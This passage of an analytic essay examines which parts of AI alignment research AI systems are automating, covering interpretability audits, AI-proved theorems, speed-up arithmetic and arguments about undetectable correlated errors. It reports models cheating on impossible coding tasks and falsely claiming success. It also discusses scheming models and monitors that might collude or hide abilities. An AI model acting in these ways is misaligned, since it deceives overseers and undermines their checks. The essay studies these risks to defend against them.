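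More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Code that didn't run properly was common in the human projects too. In one replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit, but three reruns all gave about 0.72, because the agent had used only some of the examples. The correct figure was better, but the discrepancy shows how little readers could learn from the report about what the agent had done.

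MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found (77%), and it reported 51 more. If all of those were real, the agent found 86% of the 138 known failures and the people found 63%. This comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage, because it ran three times on each project and a check counted as failed if any run failed it. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed. But the reviewers also rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that most of the extra failures were genuine.

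The agent's advantage came from running the code. When the same kind of AI couldn't run the code, or had only the report to read, it agreed with people on about 45% of the checks, which is worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions. This was partly because it gave too many projects failing marks.

A human review took 2.2 hours on average. At that rate, reviewing the 150 or so methods that agents tried for each alignment failure in the August experiment would take about 330 hours, so people can't review everything that agents now produce. According to Tan, human reviewers also disagree about what it takes for a finding to generalise, and nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent that evaluates research.

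People also still set the direction of the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it could measure progress with experiments. No published work shows an agent making a comparable decision. The move probably made the team's work easier to automate, because more of it now comes with feedback. Interpretability may therefore deserve a higher rating for feedback than it did in 2024, regardless of any improvement in AI.

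### Mathematical theory and the autumn of 2026

Theory came last in both rankings, partly because both authors thought it depends on new insights, which are hard for models to produce. If such insights are hard to automate, AI should have proved few difficult theorems by now.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If P ≠ NP, as most experts assume, the conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another result was the opposite of what most experts had expected.

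A mathematician using Anthropic's models proved a stronger, generalised form of the 1859 Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the computer-checked version runs to 17.4 million lines. Days later, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4, and no slower. Many experts had been sure that the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

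These proofs contain new ideas by any ordinary standard, so the assumption that insight is hard to automate is wrong for theorems that somebody has already stated. Some of the problems may have been close to being solved anyway. Aaronson says that many of his colleagues were closing in on one of the October results, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Being close to a solution can't explain the matrix result, which nobody seems to have been near.

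Frey and Osborne rated mathematicians very hard to automate, while GPT-4 rated them fully exposed. GPT-4's rating looks much better now, but it was based only on whether a chatbot could halve the time a task takes, so it hardly predicted that AI would prove theorems that people could not.

The record of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said in August that the company had also failed to solve other major problems it tried, and had solved none of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI has since solved at least two of them, Navier–Stokes and Riemann. Evidence of failure on stated theorems can become outdated within months, but forecasters still have little evidence about which open problem AI will solve next.

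Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. To trust such a proof, a reader only has to check that the final statement and the definitions it uses express the intended result, not read 17.4 million lines.

However, people did not always understand the correct proofs. When Aaronson wrote about the October results, people appeared to have understood almost none of them. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask OpenAI's model to piece together basic claims scattered across it. Other proofs are easier to follow, and experts have gone through and understood the one described in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), which settled a question that he and a colleague had posed in 2009. In an update to the October post, Aaronson argues that mathematicians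 who understood the new ideas could put them to many further uses, unless they are content to leave that work to AI too.

A safety researcher who wants to know what happens when one of a theorem's assumptions fails in a real system probably needs to understand the proof, but might not if all that matters is that the theorem is true.

### Alignment theory and the choice of definitions

A proof about safety is only as useful as the statement it proves. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, aims to automate alignment research. It suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that models do not yet match the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove.

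In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a preprint he never published, which contained his brightest idea. He thinks its real innovation was two definitions and the language around them, more than the theorem. The language later appeared in a 700-page book, and one of the definitions was what he calls the "magic ingredient" in his solution to a classical problem. A proof checker could not have shown in advance that the definition was a good one.

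Alignment theorists do a lot of work to make informal ideas precise. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have an explanation. The paper proposes a precise version for a restricted setting, which AI can then try to prove or refute. A list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute includes the question of which measurable quantities distinguish a network that has learned to deceive from one that has learned something harmless. This question is at an earlier stage, because an answer would have to say what to measure before anyone could prove anything about it.

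A bad choice can make a correct theorem worthless. For example, theorists might prove that the best strategies for both sides in a debate between models are honest. Resolution points out that this doesn't help if practical training never reaches those strategies.

The estimates ARC hopes to make have a similar weakness. ARC plans to use a model's internals to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a described range of inputs, even if no test has found such a failure. Suppose the estimate is one failure in a billion and is exactly right for that range. If 1% of real inputs fall outside the range and the model fails on one in a thousand of those, the true rate is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the estimate. A program that checks the mathematics would miss this error because it is in the description of the inputs.

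AI has started to contribute to alignment theory, though the clearest case concerns an old theorem. Singular learning theory is an attempt to use the geometry of a neural network's parameter settings to explain what the network learns. It relies on a theorem called resolution of singularities, which shows how to replace a shape with creases and crossings with a smooth one. According to Clark, one Resolution researcher worked with agents to write a 112-page plan for translating the existing proof into Lean. An agent then directed other agents to carry out the plan, and they produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000.

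This produced no new theorem, and a person supplied the goal and helped write the plan. But Resolution says it has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and it expects to automate more. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* claims that frontier systems can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress", and that theory offers more sources of ground truth than trying to raise a score in experiments. The claim deserves some caution because Resolution has staked its strategy on it. No published case seems to show AI proposing a definition of safety or alignment that researchers later adopted.

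Plans for using AI in this area tend to leave writing the formal statements to people. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, suggests that an AI system should describe any result it claims informally, a person should then write the formal statement by hand, and AI should be asked only for the proof. It also suggests testing how well people spot deliberately misleading formal statements. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified work at great speed, but still lists how to express safety requirements among its research questions.

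If AI made proofs easier to produce, theorists could also choose definitions faster. ARC says that one guiding principle gave it many concrete problems, and that progress on those clarified the big picture and led to more technical progress. If AI solved the concrete problems overnight, theorists could discard a bad definition in a day instead of a year. This is a guess, but it fits Moshkovitz's remark that mathematics might become heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI can check and carry out.

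### Does checkability predict the order?

All four areas contain tasks that AI does largely alone and tasks that people still do, so a task's area is a poor guide to whether AI has automated it. The amount of creativity a task requires is no better a guide. Most of the automated tasks have a reliable way to check the result.

There are good reasons to expect tasks with checkable results to be automated earlier. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can score. Users can also make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 150 independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. Without a check, users would have to pick an attempt at random, which would still have only a 2% chance of being right. People are also more willing to hand over work if they can tell when it has gone wrong.

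The table applies the idea to nine tasks from the record.

| Task | Seems creative | Reliable check | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an audit that someone has described | No | Partly | Mostly AI |
| Judging whether a test is valid | No | No | People |
| Deciding what to measure | Yes | No | People |
| Getting past a stated barrier | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Running a specified interpretability experiment | No | Partly | AI, under direction |
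| Judging whether a finding generalises | No | No | People, with AI help |
| Finding a training method that raises a known score | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Choosing a definition | Yes | No | People |

The prediction that AI would take the tasks whose results can be at least partly checked is right for all nine tasks, while the prediction that it would take the uncreative tasks and leave the creative ones to people is right for four. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because labelling the tasks requires judgement, and anyone who labels them after seeing who does the work can make the pattern look cleaner than it is. A fair test would need raters to label the tasks before the outcomes are known.

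The record is also biased toward checkable work. When AI proves a famous theorem, the result is widely known within days. If AI had proposed an excellent definition of honesty last month, researchers might take years to recognise it, and the table would still list that work under "people". Some of the apparent gap between checkable and uncheckable work could therefore come from the difficulty of recognising uncheckable achievements.

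Being easy to check is neither enough for a task to be automated nor strictly necessary. In Epoch AI's trial, agents failed to copy an article to two websites correctly because they were bad at operating a computer by sight, even though anyone could check the result at a glance. Models got better at designing evaluations within about a year, even though only METR's staff could judge whether a design was any good. At most, the evidence supports the view that checkability matters a great deal among tasks for which AI already has the basic skills, and that tasks that are harder to check may be automated later, after a delay of unknown length.

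Future events could show which explanation is right. If ease of checking matters most, AI should settle open conjectures in alignment theory before it can reliably decide, without help, which dangers an evaluation should cover. A forecast that ranks whole areas, with evaluations first and theory last, suggests the opposite order.

### The two rankings against the record

The table checks the January forecast and the May ranking against the same evidence. It mostly tests the reasons behind the rankings, because nobody has measured whether any area has reached the tenfold speed-up in the January forecast, and AI does not yet run the whole research process in any area, which is the milestone the May ranking predicts. Each place in the table is a rank among the five areas that both cover.

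| Area | January | May | What has happened | How the rankings look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1 | 4 | AI runs and scores tests; people mostly decide what to measure and whether a test is valid | January is right about running tests, May about design |
| Control | 2 | 3 | OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in its internal controls; little else is public | Untestable so far |
| Interpretability | 3 | 2 | Agents run and check experiments; people choose the direction | A middle place looks reasonable; May's top mark for feedback looks too generous |
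| Scalable oversight | 4 | 1 | Agents far outdid two researchers on one scored problem, with no clear benefit in production | January looks too pessimistic about scored problems; May's first place is unproven |
| Theory | 5 | 5 | AI proves stated theorems that experts could not; people choose the definitions | Both wrong about proofs, and so far right about definitions |
| Red teaming | Not ranked | Not ranked | Agents find failures once people define success | No place to test; Hobbhahn's view that it would come early looks right |

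Interpretability experiments can give good feedback, but that feedback helps only if someone uses it. Most of the projects that Bai and colleagues examined still failed a check on coherence or reproducibility, and reviewers disagree about what the results show beyond the original model.

Scalable oversight is the hardest area to place. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents invented methods for a problem in this area, which Hobbhahn had expected to be automated late because the area lacks concepts. But people had already supplied the main concept by recasting the problem of supervising a system that knows more than you as a small model teaching a larger one. The ten failures in the August experiment concern training models to behave better, which neither ranking lists as a separate area.

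Theory could still be the last area to speed up tenfold, even after this autumn. If a theorist spends half the week choosing definitions and half proving things about them, instant proofs would at most double the pace, unless they also made it quicker to tell a good definition from a bad one. Evaluations could be the first area to speed up tenfold for the same reason. If running tests takes 90% of the work, automating only that part would be enough, and people could still decide what to measure. Whether January's order is right therefore depends on how researchers in each area divide their time, and nobody has published those figures.

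## What the evidence means for plans to automate alignment research

The way researchers divide their time also limits how much automation can speed up a whole field. As AI makes coding and experiments faster, other tasks, including the judgements behind any decision to release a model, take up a larger share of researchers' time.

### How much faster a mostly exposed week can go

In the invented research week, E1 tasks such as writing code filled 60% of the time and interpreting results, an E2 task, filled 20%. The last 20% went to choosing questions and judging safety evidence, which counted as E0. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of the work gets faster:

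speed-up = 1 / (unaffected share + affected share ÷ factor)

The factor is how many times faster the affected tasks become.

| Change | Speed-up | Time needed for the old 40-hour week's work |
|---|---|---|
| E1 tasks take half as long | 1.43 | 28 hours |
| E1 tasks take a tenth as long | 2.17 | 18.4 hours |
| E1 and E2 tasks take a tenth as long | 3.57 | 11.2 hours |
| E1 and E2 tasks take no time at all | 5 | 8 hours |

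With full credit for E2 tasks, this week has an exposure of 0.8. That score is compatible with any speed-up from 1.67, if AI only halves the time for every exposed task, to nearly 5, if those tasks take almost no time. A more exposed area can therefore speed up less. An area with an exposure of 0.95 speeds up by a factor of 1.9 if its exposed tasks go twice as fast, well below the 3.57 this week reaches if its exposed tasks go ten times as fast.

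Choosing questions and judging evidence take up the last fifth of the time here. Even if everything else took no time, AI would have to halve that fifth to reach the tenfold speed-up in the January 2026 forecast.

Once the other tasks take a tenth as long, choosing and judging take up 8 of the remaining 11.2 hours. Halving the time they take would raise the overall speed-up from 3.57 to 5.56, while making everything else another ten times faster would raise it only to 4.81. A modest speed-up of the least exposed tasks can therefore save more time than a much larger speed-up of the most exposed ones.

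Small differences in the unaffected share also matter when comparing fields. If capabilities researchers spent only a tenth of their week on unaffected tasks, the same tenfold gain on the rest would make them 5.3 times as fast. Alignment researchers would then fall behind even though AI helped both groups equally with their exposed tasks. But capabilities researchers probably spend more time waiting for computers, which could cancel out their advantage.

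These figures assume that tasks happen one after another, that AI's work is as good as the work it replaces, that the mix of tasks stays fixed, and that using AI creates no new work. If people have to spend 15 minutes reviewing AI output for every hour a task used to take, the 32 hours of exposed work require 8 hours of review, and the speed-up falls from 3.57 to 2.08.

Research could also speed up more than the formula predicts if the mix of tasks changes. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. Instead of choosing carefully among ten ideas, a team could have agents try all ten. This would reduce the time people spend choosing, but only where a test can reliably show which idea worked best.

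### The AI Security Institute's argument

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that AI's work could be worse on the tasks that matter most without anyone noticing. They worry that developers could fail to align the next model but believe they had succeeded. They assume that the agents doing the research are not deliberately sabotaging it. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the model, because its developers would then at least know that they had failed.

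Their argument against relying on a plan in which each generation of agents helps people to assess the next has six steps:

1. The plan needs an overall safety assessment that is accurate and shows a low risk.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Some errors will therefore get past review, whoever does the work.
4. Errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find than errors in human research.
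5. The errors will be correlated across studies, so a large body of evidence can be much weaker than it looks.
6. Trial and error can't safely correct the assessment, because the mistake might come to light only after the release of a dangerous model.

They conclude that agents must learn to do these tasks reliably the first time, and that no existing training method is known to achieve this.

The hard-to-supervise tasks include judging how much researchers can infer about the real danger from a good result on an honesty test or in an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Someone also has to combine the results and decide whether the research has covered enough of the problem.

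Whole fields have made such judgements badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have decades to correct a mistake, as physicists did.

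Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which could reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and future arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

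These reasons are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. The figures also don't measure how many errors go unnoticed, because testers caught these ones. A better test would compare how often reviewers miss equally serious mistakes in AI and human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team searches for them with AI help.

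The argument about correlated errors is stronger because it applies even when every individual study is sound. Suppose that, before any research, there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it is secretly working against its developers. Ten studies then test for scheming, and each would miss a scheming model half the time but never raise a false alarm. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

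Now suppose all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, none of them can detect scheming. With that risk included, the chance that the model is scheming is about 9%, more than 90 times as high as without it. Automation would make it easy to run another 90 studies with the same assumption, but they would lower the chance only from 9.2% to 9.1%.

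Anthropic's August experiment gives some reason to expect this kind of overlap. Chen and colleagues found that 95% of the agents' methods for reducing power seeking used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The monitor that approved the methods ran on the same model as the agents. A blind spot in that model could have affected both the research and the check on it, though this doesn't show that the agents and the monitor shared any errors.

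The argument by Bowkis and colleagues shows that a hundredfold increase in research output could leave developers only slightly better informed about whether a model is safe. It doesn't show that people working alone would produce a safe assessment, because human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors.

### Speed without a measure of quality

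An exposure score measures time saved at equal quality, so a rater has to know how good the AI's work is. Suppose a safety assessment takes a person 20 days and an AI one day, but a fifth of the AI's assessments are wrong. If reviewers catch every wrong one and the AI starts again, it needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the task takes 1.25 days plus review time. If reviewers miss all the errors, the task takes one day plus review time, so the undetected errors make the AI look faster.

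A rater who relied on these times would move safety assessments from E0 to E1. If the rater also moved the rest of the last fifth to E1, exposure in the invented week, counting E2 tasks in full, would rise to 1, and the calculation would no longer give a limit of five.

It would be safer to leave such tasks unscored until someone has tested AI on similar problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of these problems. One is work that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, which lets researchers test whether a method helps the non-experts. The other is research published after the model's training data ends. Raters could then compare error rates as well as working times, but they would still have to judge how far the results apply to a new model that nobody understands yet.

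### Could AI help people judge the hard tasks?

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, but thinks automated experiments could make the evaluation much easier. People can judge work by examining the work itself or how someone produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader could check the physics or look into the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith argues that experiments can improve both kinds of judgement.

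Automated researchers could help people examine the content of conceptual work by running large numbers of experiments on debate and other oversight techniques to find out which ones lead judges to the right answer. They could also help people examine how AI produced the work, by studying how a model's behaviour changes between tasks that people can check and tasks that they can't, and by doing far more interpretability research to find out what the model is doing internally. People would then have better grounds for trusting the work, mostly from the kind of research that AI can probably automate first.

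Carlsmith also points out that the AI in such a plan only needs to match top human experts, so people would review work at roughly their own level. If people could solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise good alignment research. He admits that research by human colleagues is easier to judge, because there is usually good evidence that they are trying to do it well.

Other fields also have this problem. A company that wants AI to devise business strategies or cancer treatments has to evaluate work that no simple score captures, so it has a financial reason to find better ways to evaluate it. Carlsmith worries that those methods may come too late, after AI has made capabilities research much faster.

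Carlsmith's reply is a good reason to automate experimental research even if conceptual research is the bottleneck. It is less convincing for the overall safety assessment. Carlsmith describes a safety case as at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing oversight techniques split a question into parts and rely on the answers being easy to recombine. But in a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on each other. Researchers could test ways of combining such answers on questions with known outcomes, so Carlsmith's automated experimenters might help solve this problem.

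Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, traces this dispute to two disagreements: how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on current ones, and whether models will improve gradually or in large jumps. Gradual progress favours Carlsmith's position, because what researchers learn about one generation is then more likely to hold for the next. When Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the capability gap was small, with Chen and colleagues putting the two models at 156 and 158 on a general index. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a plan in which the next model is far more capable than its assessor.

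Anthropic has a different hope, based on its experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learned from a weaker teacher. If agents found a method that worked across many domains, people could take the weak teacher's place. They might judge, as best they could, how well an agent had planned a research project, and the method would use their judgements to train a model that judged plans better than they could. That model could then score other agents' work on fuzzy tasks.

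Wen and colleagues think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers extend automation to problems that no program can score. Such a solution would answer the Institute's argument directly, because people would no longer have to judge the work correctly, only well enough to draw out abilities the stronger model already had.

The results so far are mixed. Even a successful method would be hard to recognise on a hard-to-supervise task such as a safety assessment, because researchers need the correct answers to score the method and nobody has them.

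The type of error also matters. A student can learn to ignore a teacher's random mistakes because they don't form a pattern. But if every reviewer believes that a certain warning sign is harmless, the labels will all contain the same mistake, and the student may learn it. Shared errors like this make a task hard to supervise. Researchers could test this idea by giving a weak teacher a known bias and checking whether the student picks it up.

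Chen and colleagues write that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They chose alignment failures with benchmarks partly so they could judge whether a method worked by an objective score instead of relying on fallible human judgment.

### Proposals that make sense in any order

The strongest practical proposal is to make more safety problems measurable. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends building deliberately misaligned models to study, better experiments for comparing oversight methods, and simulated environments for AI control. Anthropic's experiments support this proposal, since agents made rapid progress once people had built good tests. The proposal also doesn't require a forecast of which area AI will automate first, because good tests help human researchers too.

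Better measurement would have to improve feedback on safety research a great deal to reverse the January forecast. In the forecast's model, raising every safety area's feedback rating by one point adds 0.29 to the safety average. To close the 1.24-point gap with capabilities research, safety's average feedback rating would have to rise by about 4.3 points, from 3.4 to 7.7. That is slightly above the current rating for capabilities research and seems unlikely for conceptual work.

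Measurement can also go wrong. If agents start to design the metrics as well as the methods, a flaw in a metric will affect all the research that uses it. Some dangers have no benchmark because they are rare or first appear in more capable models. To find them earlier, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each new generation's failures from what researchers knew about the previous one. They also suggest a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

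Some tests will be slow even when they are accurate. The agents in the August experiment could try about 150 methods in 48 hours because each method took about half an hour to train. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked for three days, five agents, each running one test at a time, would need 90 days to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment research could fall behind capabilities research for this reason. They propose training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

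In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn recommends building automated procedures that developers can plug each new model into as soon as it arrives. His example is a monitor that watches another AI system. Before a new model is ready, a team would prepare tests of whether it hides its abilities and whether it would collude with the system it watches. If the model passes, the team can use it as the monitor immediately. This approach requires knowing what current AI can do, which researchers can find out by trying, but it doesn't require a forecast. The January forecast favours this kind of tool-building above its other proposals, but warns that the tools might also speed up capabilities research.

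Some alignment research has to be done early, even if a forecast ranks it late for automation. Hobbhahn points out that a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Researchers therefore need ways to measure or reduce that recognition before they can trust their other evaluations.

Early access to new models would help whichever safety area speeds up first. The January forecast suggests that a company could use a new model only for safety research for one month before using it to improve capabilities. That month would produce about three and a half months of work at the old pace if the model made safety researchers 3.57 times as fast, or about six weeks of work if it made them 1.43 times as fast. A team that spent half the month setting up its tools would lose much of the benefit, so early access works best if the team prepares beforehand, as Hobbhahn advises.

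Early access also carries a risk, because people have had the least time to assess the newest model. Hobbhahn supports giving priority to defensive teams, including trusted outside groups, but only if there is some reason to think they can use the model safely. A scheming model could do more damage in safety research than in most other work.

The January forecast also recommends that companies reserve a share of their computing power for automated safety research. This matters even in areas that currently need little computing power, such as theory, because AI agents need it to do any research. Fields that are short of people today could run short of computing power once agents do most of the work. The April experiment cost about $18,000, so a budget of $10 million would pay for roughly 550 similar efforts. Each would need a well-built test, so the money would achieve little without better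 measurement.

Hobbhahn asks which safety methods could turn $1 billion of computing power into predictable gains. One of his candidates is training a monitor and an attacking model against each other, because more training should steadily improve the monitor. He also warns that winning support inside a company takes time and that computing power may be in especially high demand when safety teams need it most. Companies would therefore do better to agree early on a share of computing power for safety, even if they don't yet know which area will use it.

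None of these measures adds much time if capabilities research keeps accelerating. Carlsmith considers limits on the pace of AI development extremely important even if alignment research is successfully automated, because doing all the research during a rapid acceleration would still be very dangerous.

### Proposals that depend on the order

Writing research specifications early is worthwhile only if AI learns to carry out projects long before it learns to choose them. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers in some fields should spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals for future AI systems to carry out, instead of doing the projects themselves. He thinks this suits research that many agents can do in parallel, and suits sequential research less well, presumably because early results change what the later steps should be.

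Such proposals may not be useful for long. In 2025, Hobbhahn expected that AI would need well-scoped projects until it could handle research lasting about a working day, and would then cope with vaguer ones. AI passed that threshold in 2026 on METR's tests, which are mostly software-based, though perhaps not yet in open-ended research. In the August experiment, starting from a human researcher's idea brought no clear benefit.

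That experiment tested ideas for solving problems that people had already defined and learned to measure. A specification helps in a different way, by explaining what to measure, what would count as success and how an agent might cheat. People still supplied most of this in both Anthropic experiments. Researchers who want to prepare for automation should therefore probably write fewer detailed methods and more careful descriptions of problems. The April agents' poor results with a ready-made list of specific ideas also support this.

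Moving people to tasks that resist automation depends most on correctly predicting the order in which tasks will be automated. The January forecast recommends that human researchers concentrate on conceptual thinking, new insights and threat modelling, and leave engineering-heavy work for AI to do later. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people for vaguer and riskier projects. In the invented week, choosing questions and judging evidence took up the equivalent of two people in a team of ten. If AI did everything else ten times faster and the team kept the same mix of tasks, those two activities would occupy about seven of the ten.

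A team could make a costly mistake by following a ranking of whole research areas. Theory came last in both the January and May rankings, so a funder might have trained more people to prove theorems, which AI learned to do in 2026. A funder who looked at individual tasks would have been more likely to pay for people who choose definitions and decide which theorems would matter for safety.

Postponing engineering work until AI can do it is also risky. If AI takes two years longer than expected, the research will be two years late. People may need experience running experiments to judge those that agents run. A cautious team would move people off engineering work gradually, as it sees AI doing particular tasks well, and would keep enough people doing hands-on research to notice when the agents make mistakes.
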